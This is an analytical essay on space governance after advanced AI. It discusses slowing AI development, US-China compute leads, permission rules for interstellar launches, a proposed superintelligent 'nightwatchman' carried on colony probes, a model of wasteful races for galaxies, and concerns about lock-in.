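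Verification could also fail for political reasons. Jeremie Harris, who advises on AI security, calls a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. In an interview on Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he adds that nobody yet has the technology to confirm that China has stopped. Asteroid industry should be easier to monitor than software because it gives off heat and moves large amounts of material. But a space treaty would face the same obstacle in the Senate, which is a reason to begin with conditions in national licenses and informal agreements between governments.

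### Slowing AI to buy time

Governments could also postpone the problem by slowing the intelligence explosion that would make large space industry possible. MacAskill likes this idea because it might delay many dangerous decisions at once. The leading country could keep humans involved in AI research and avoid pooling the computing power of separate companies. He estimates that pooling would roughly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. Mandatory safety tests would also slow progress. He concedes that laws against faster software progress would be hard to enforce, and that plans for a single leading country or project could concentrate power dangerously.

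In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make "pacing" possible. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines this as influencing when developers in a country, or in the whole world, build AIs above a specified level of capability. President Trump opposes a slowdown. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he believes the United States must keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts.

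Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the United States can probably withstand a slowdown because it has nine times as much computing power for AI as China. According to Forethought, he expects that computing power to produce faster research and a far larger AI workforce as AI takes over research. He thinks the main danger is two setbacks at once, such as a slowdown while chip export controls fail.

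ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It uses an estimate that leading American labs have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, which should put them about 13 months ahead, but their measured lead is only about seven months. ChinaTalk attributes much of the difference to "drafting", in which Chinese labs save effort by learning from existing American models and methods. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and slow down somewhat too.

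A factor of 16 is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of computing power accounts for a little over three months of the United States' 13-month advantage. Giving up half of its computing power would therefore reduce that advantage by about the same amount, before counting any slowdown in China. That supports Parrack's answer, though past trends may not hold once AI does most of the research.

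The value of those months for control of space depends on how fast industry grows. If a seven-month lead in AI became a seven-month lead in self-replicating industry, the leader would have 1.8 times its rival's capacity with capacity doubling every eight months, and 128 times with capacity doubling every month. If the leader gave up three of the seven months, those figures would fall to 1.4 and 16. An American government that expected monthly doubling would therefore have much more to lose by slowing down. Faster doubling would also mean that everyone else had much more to lose if no one slowed down.

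A promise to slow down once the lead is large enough may never take effect. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply that a bigger lead was always better. A space agreement that took effect when the leader felt secure would have the same flaw, so it would need a numerical threshold that both sides could check.

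Keeping a lead can also make an agreement harder to reach. Export controls might make it safer for the United States to slow down, but they also give China a reason to doubt that it would get a fair share of the solar system. MacAskill recommends a promise to share power and protect Chinese sovereignty. This might help, but China would have to believe the promise before knowing whether the United States would still need its cooperation.

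Another drawback of slowing AI is that it would delay the factories and also the AI advisers that could help people make better decisions about space. Limits on industry would let the advisers arrive first. MacAskill suggests international limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year, or rules that require people to supervise robots. He expects these to be easier to enforce because large construction projects are visible and take time. If countries limited growth in power generation to 10% a year, it would double about every seven years, and industry on Earth would need about 95 years to use as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun. AI could meanwhile keep improving with the chips the agreement allowed, as long as its owners did not use it to escape the limits.

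## Proposed conditions on launches to other stars

Limits inside the solar system depend on inspectors who can visit the machines and governments that can punish the owners. Neither could act in time at another star. Several writers therefore want separate conditions on the first launches that could found a colony. The mildest proposal is an agreement to ask permission first, and the strictest would put an AI guardian on every craft.

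### How far a government can reach

Governments struggle to rule places their orders take a long time to reach. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, such as the time it took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century.

| Destination | Time for a radio message, one way | Compared with three months |
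|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 4 hours | about 1/500 |
| Alpha Centauri | 4.25 years | 17 times |
| A star 1,000 light-years away | 1,000 years | 4,000 times |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 10 million times |

The edge of the solar system is a natural boundary for launch conditions, because there is little to settle between Neptune and the nearest stars except comets and small icy bodies. Comparing government within that boundary to Britain's rule of colonial Australia makes it look easier than it is likely to be, because the ships that took orders to Australia could also carry soldiers. A message reaches Neptune in hours, but a police ship might take years.

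Punishment is almost useless between galaxies. If someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbors might learn of it millions of years later, and each would probably rather strengthen its own defenses than fight a distant war. Forethought concludes that any rule has to prevent violations where they would occur.

Speed also matters because people have longer to recall a slower craft. The last column below shows how long after launch they could send a recall order and still reach the craft before it arrived at Alpha Centauri.

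| Speed of the craft | Travel time | Time left to send a recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the speed of light | 85 years | 81 years |
| 50% | 8.5 years | 4.25 years |
| 99% | 4.3 years | 16 days |

The argument from distance has limits. A colony that Earth cannot govern could still bring its own government. Independence is also not a harm in itself, and if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, a badly run colony might not threaten anyone else. Forethought names three dangers that remain. Colonies might waste enormous resources racing each other to unclaimed stars. One might create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming, and outsiders might be unable to stop it. Or one might destroy everyone, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.

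Physicists don't know whether anyone could cause vacuum decay. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a civilization with the most advanced technology could trigger it deliberately. Spreading to more star systems protects a civilization against most disasters, but Ord has pointed out that it only creates more opportunities for this kind. If a billion systems each had a one-in-a-million chance of ever causing such a disaster, about a thousand would be expected to do so.

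Not everything that leaves the solar system poses these dangers. Voyager 1, for example, cannot build anything, and at its present speed it would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Alpha Centauri. Forethought would exempt craft that are very slow or carry no self-replicating technology, though it admits that nobody knows exactly how capable a craft must be to be dangerous.

### Permission before launch

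MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that would forbid launching probes to settle other star systems for a time, or without wide approval. It would still allow scientific probes if inspectors could tell them from seed factories. Searching the cargo might not be enough, since Armstrong and Sandberg's preferred self-copying machine weighs only 30 grams. A rule that let scientific craft fly past their targets but not stop would be easier to enforce. A craft with no means of braking cannot build anything when it arrives, and inspectors could look for engines and fuel before launch. They would also have to look for sails, which might let a very light craft brake using the light of the star ahead.

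Loosening the rule to let people bring resources home from other stars, as long as they founded no settlement, would probably be a mistake. Accelerating a kilogram of metal to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, more than five million times the energy the Mercury model allows for processing it. Nobody would use that much energy to import metal while any remained in the solar system. An operation big enough to mine another system and launch the products home would also already have most of what it needed to settle there.

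The United States would have to agree to these conditions, and it would give up the most because it may soon have nearly all the world's launch capacity. In the notes for its podcast episode, Forethought lists reasons why American dominance in space could shape a "grand bargain" with China even if no space race happens. For instance, China might accept limits on its AI in return for a guaranteed share of space.

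American policy currently favors settlement. The Space.com report *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026) describes a November 3 presidential declaration asserting the right of American citizens to develop and settle the solar system under American law. The declaration added no programs or money. The right it asserts covers only the solar system, so a condition on launches to other stars would not contradict it. A government could accept such a condition without giving up anything it expects to do in the coming decades.

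As an alternative to delay, 80,000 Hours suggests that countries decide in advance how to allocate property in space and restrict weapons there. Agreeing on ownership might also make delay easier, because people who already own a distant galaxy have less reason to rush to it.

### The space supplement to *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a policy called Plan A but does not predict that it will be adopted. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The world makes AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delays superintelligence until 2040.

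A supplement, the *Space Governance Plan*, extends the scenario to other stars. The AI Futures Project classifies it as "speculative analysis", separate from the policies that make up Plan A. The supplement assumes that resources in other star systems will belong to someone and considers how to protect that ownership. One possibility is to require every probe that colonizes another system to carry a superintelligent nightwatchman, which would stop the colony from sending probes to seize what belongs to others.

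If ten billion people divided Ord's affectable universe equally, each would get two galaxies. An equal division would need rules for people born later and for whether owners may sell.

The supplement also considers universal rules about how owners may use what they own. According to Forethought, it discusses markets and democratic votes as ways to decide which actions are harmful enough to forbid everywhere, and how people could choose and revise the rules. Slavery and torture are obvious candidates for a ban. But the supplement says superintelligent AI might have to think a lot to define them precisely, since it is unclear, for example, exactly which experiences count as negative, or whether a painful experience is acceptable when a very good life requires it.

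A critic asked why, if AI could answer such questions, the scenario's delegates would not have it work out the rest of moral philosophy before they negotiated a treaty for the universe. A co-author of the scenario largely agreed, saying that handing most of these problems to AI was basically right and that the scenario gave specific answers only to show what a solution might look like. The co-author also conceded that AI might not become good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. This gap is serious because a treaty written with the help of philosophically weak AI could make a mistake permanent in billions of galaxies.

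Industry might leave Earth well before that treaty. AI Futures Project describes world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with strict limits on AI progress and robot production. If energy use grew as fast, waste heat could warm the planet by several degrees. That would give much of this industry a reason to move into space before there was a superintelligence to advise on how far it should expand.

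### How a nightwatchman would work

The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used "nightwatchman state" for a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. Forethought takes the idea from one passage of the *AI 2040* supplement and develops it as follows.

1. **Before launch.** People decide on the nightwatchman's design and rules, and nobody sends a probe capable of settling until they have. This may take a long time, both because the rules need careful thought and because technology must be advanced enough to show which dangers they have to cover.
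2. **On arrival.** The nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else in the colony. It watches the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligences, which must either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it.
3. **As the colony grows.** It checks how people use computing power and other resources, perhaps by monitoring every large industrial facility. It looks for superweapons, unauthorized spacecraft and attempts to blind or disable it. It stops theft from other systems, acts that could destroy the universe and suffering on an astronomical scale, and leaves the settlers to govern themselves in everything else.
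4. **When the colony launches its own probes.** It lets a probe leave only with a copy of the nightwatchman on board, and only if the launch obeys any rules against wasteful racing. In this way the system spreads as far as the settlers do.
5. **When the rules change.** It accepts updates from legitimate authorities. Everyone might vote to add a prohibition, for example, or scientists might discover a new way to destroy the universe that every nightwatchman needs to know about.

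The nightwatchman might also enforce contracts. Suppose a person on Earth agrees to devote some resources to what a partner in Andromeda values, and the partner promises to do the same for them. If the partner cheats, the person on Earth could keep the bargain for more than two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman at each end could check that both sides comply and enforce the deal. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen could collect taxes for public goods such as research or defense against aliens.

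Carrying a nightwatchman should not slow a probe down much, because a probe that can build a colony unaided needs very capable AI anyway. But the nightwatchman would probably have to control the first factory from the start, since anyone else who ran the factory could build machines to overpower the nightwatchman.

It would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures to be far below one across all colonies and the whole future. With a billion colonies, each would need a failure rate well below one in a billion. Identical copies would all share any mistake in the design. Using several designs could avoid this, but each extra design is another chance to make a mistake. The table uses a 1% chance of a serious flaw in each design, independent of the others.

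| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 63% | practically zero |

The best number of nightwatchman designs depends on the danger. If one colony can destroy everything, a single flawed design could be fatal, so it is better to test one design thoroughly. If the worst a colony can do is mistreat its own inhabitants, several designs are better, because a flaw in one would leave the others working. These recommendations conflict, because the same nightwatchman is supposed to deal with both dangers.

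The article describes guarantees as a crux. It would probably oppose the whole proposal if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. It says no present government should have such power, because surveillance built to find terrorists can also find dissidents. But it expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified jobs.

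### The race these rules are meant to prevent

How much would a race to the galaxies really waste? Hanson calls the worst case "burning the cosmic commons", in which competitors use up most of what they have in order to grab more. In an online discussion of posts by the computer scientist Wei Dai, one participant illustrated it with a small model. Two players, A and B, each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2. Each can burn some of its own half to send more or better ships, and wins a share of Galaxy 2 in proportion to what it burns. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

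*U* = 0.5 − *a* + *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Burning a little more is worthwhile for A as long as it adds more to A's share of Galaxy 2 than it costs at home. The two are equal when

*b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)² = 1

The players are in the same position, so *a* = *b*. The equation becomes 1 ÷ 4*a* = 1, which gives *a* = 0.25. Each player burns half of what it owned, wins half of Galaxy 2 and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split Galaxy 2, each would have finished with one whole galaxy. The algebra is right, and the solution is a maximum because each additional amount burned wins less than the one before.

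The waste would grow with the number of players. By the same method, *n* equal players would together burn (*n* − 1) ÷ *n* of a galaxy, so ten players would burn 90% of Galaxy 1.

The result depends heavily on how much extra burning increases a player's share. In the model, a player that burns twice as much as its rival wins two-thirds of the new galaxy. If shares are instead proportional to *a*ʳ and *b*ʳ, each player burns *r* ÷ 4. When *r* is small, burning more than a rival brings little advantage.

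| *r* | Share won by burning twice as much | Part of its own half that each player burns | Each player's final holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 5% | 0.975 galaxies |
| 1 (the original model) | 67% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 0.5 |

Skeptics in the discussion thought the first row was close to the truth. In their view, a tiny fraction of a civilization's resources might launch an enormous number of probes at almost the speed of light, and using more resources could hardly make them faster. Physics partly supports this view. The table compares launches to Andromeda, ignoring the energy needed for braking.

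| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Energy, compared with 99% | Arrival after a light signal |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 25,000 years |
| 99.9% | 3.5 times | 2,500 years |
| 99.99% | 11 times | 250 years |
| 99.999% | 37 times | 25 years |

Each step takes more than three times as much energy as the one before. The time saved is trivial compared with a journey of 2.5 million years. But if whoever arrives first can hold the whole galaxy, a lead of a few centuries might be worth almost any amount of energy. So how much energy is wasted depends partly on whether later arrivals could still get a share.

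The size of the loss also depends on how many times the race is run. The model has only one new galaxy. If players could launch straight from home to billions of galaxies, they could burn at most their own galaxy, a negligible part of the total. The loss would be much larger if craft could travel only between neighboring galaxies and colonies burned much of each galaxy to reach the next. To burn that much, colonies would have to extract a star's energy quickly, since a star left to shine naturally lasts millions or billions of years.

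Some participants expected rivals to negotiate long before they burned any resources. Another replied that the negotiation would favor whoever could credibly threaten to burn everything, so a cautious or altruistic player would get a worse deal. This is a better argument for rules than the waste a race would cause, because it applies even if the race never happens.

Fixing the shares in advance would remove the motive to race. If A and B each get half of Galaxy 2 no matter how much they burn, burning more only leaves them with less. Nightwatchmen could enforce the division by stopping ships bound for someone else's half. Enforcement has to cover everyone, because in the model, if B burns nothing and A burns even the smallest amount, A wins all of Galaxy 2.

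### Whether the authority would itself be the lock-in

If one unauthorized launch could take what everyone else had agreed to leave alone, some authority would have to be able to stop every launch. Hanson and Stocker fear that an authority strong enough to enforce a long wait would itself end up deciding the future, which waiting was supposed to prevent.

The authority's task would get harder as industry grew. The table shows how long solar collectors would take to gather enough energy to accelerate the very light craft based on Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram machine to half the speed of light. It assumes that the collectors turn a third of the light they catch into useful power.

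| Power available | Time to gather the energy for one launch |
|---|---|
| All of humanity's present energy use | 10 months |
| Collectors catching as much sunlight as reaches Earth | 2.3 hours |
| A Dyson swarm catching 0.1% of the Sun's light | 0.004 seconds |

Nobody could hide such a launch today. Once the swarm in the last row existed, the owner of a billionth of it could gather the energy for a launch in about six weeks. The authority would then have to watch even fairly small owners of solar collectors. A cap on power in space would let it do the same job with far less surveillance.

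The authority would also have to stop almost every launch. Suppose someone tries to launch a probe once a year and the authority stops 99% of the attempts. The chance that no probe gets away is 37% over a century and practically zero over a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of letting none through in a thousand years, the authority would have to stop 99.99% of attempts. For comparison, *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. An authority that missed launches at the same rate would let through about one in every 67.

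One escaped probe might not defeat the purpose of the delay. A fast probe would reach Alpha Centauri in a little over four years, then have to build an industry before it could launch many probes of its own. If that took about 30 years, as in the Mercury model, people at home would have time to notice and send their own craft to most other stars first. They would lose one system and probably have to end the wait early. An authority prepared to do this could tolerate a few escapes and would not need to watch everyone so closely. However, Forethought warns that a nightwatchman sent after a rogue colony might arrive too late to control it, and a head start at home would not help against vacuum decay.

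Defenders of these proposals answer the charge of lock-in partly by pointing to the authority's narrow remit. Forethought describes the nightwatchman as close to the minimum amount of lock-in that avoids catastrophe, and contrasts it with a wise AI that makes every important decision in each star system. But to stop even a few kinds of act, the nightwatchman would have to see nearly everything and be able to defeat anyone, so its powers would be much broader than its remit. Its software would also have to follow its code exactly, and the code would have to be a good one. A mathematical proof could establish only the first. If the code defined "astronomical suffering" wrongly, a perfectly secure nightwatchman would enforce the mistake.

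Another reply is that the authority could be temporary. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after people had settled every reachable system and the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of each other's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could not then spread to the others. Most lives might be lived after that point, so only a small fraction would be under surveillance. The separation is on the order of 100 billion years away, though, so the authority would be temporary only in an unusual sense. Forethought acknowledges that switching off the nightwatchmen would also end the protection against suffering.

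A ban on launches from the solar system could expire much sooner, for example after 20 years, but the parties would then have to agree on what follows it. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar AI as the centerpiece of a treaty between the United States and China, to prevent an all-out race to superintelligence. A commenter on the idea of using such an AI for a transition pointed out that the terms of the exit depend on what each side gets if they fail to agree. On Earth, the fallback could be existing property rights without war, but unclaimed resources in space have no obvious equivalent. As with an interim cap on space industry, a free-for-all or a continued ban would give whichever side preferred it a reason to let the talks fail. A fallback that divided space into fixed shares might avoid this, but people would have to agree on it before anyone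 knew who was ahead.

The third reply concerns revision, where the ban and the nightwatchman differ most. People in the solar system could amend a ban within hours of deciding to. Among colonies up to 1,000 light-years from Earth, an amendment would take up to 3,000 years, because the proposal, the votes and the result would each need up to 1,000 years to travel. If Andromeda were included, the process would take 7.5 million years. Eventually the most distant colonies could not receive messages at all. Forethought does not expect later updates about new physical dangers to be necessary, because science should have found the main ones before anyone leaves. It does not say the same about moral mistakes. Making the rules easier to change would not solve this, because anyone who learned to forge an update could then take over every colony it reached.

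So these replies are a fairly good defense of a temporary ban, provided that several governments share the power to enforce it and none can take over the inspectors. They are a much weaker defense of the nightwatchman, whose rules would be nearly permanent from the first launch.

Before then, people could practice closer to home and learn how their rules fail while they can still change them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested giving people ten times more resources and seeing what went wrong before repeating the step. The commenter counted about nine steps before everyone had an equal share of a Dyson swarm. That is roughly right if people start with all the sunlight that reaches Earth, but from present energy use it would take about 13. If industry doubled every eight months and people stopped for five years after each step to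 study the results, the whole process would take just under a century. By Ord's estimate, people would lose about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies by waiting that long.
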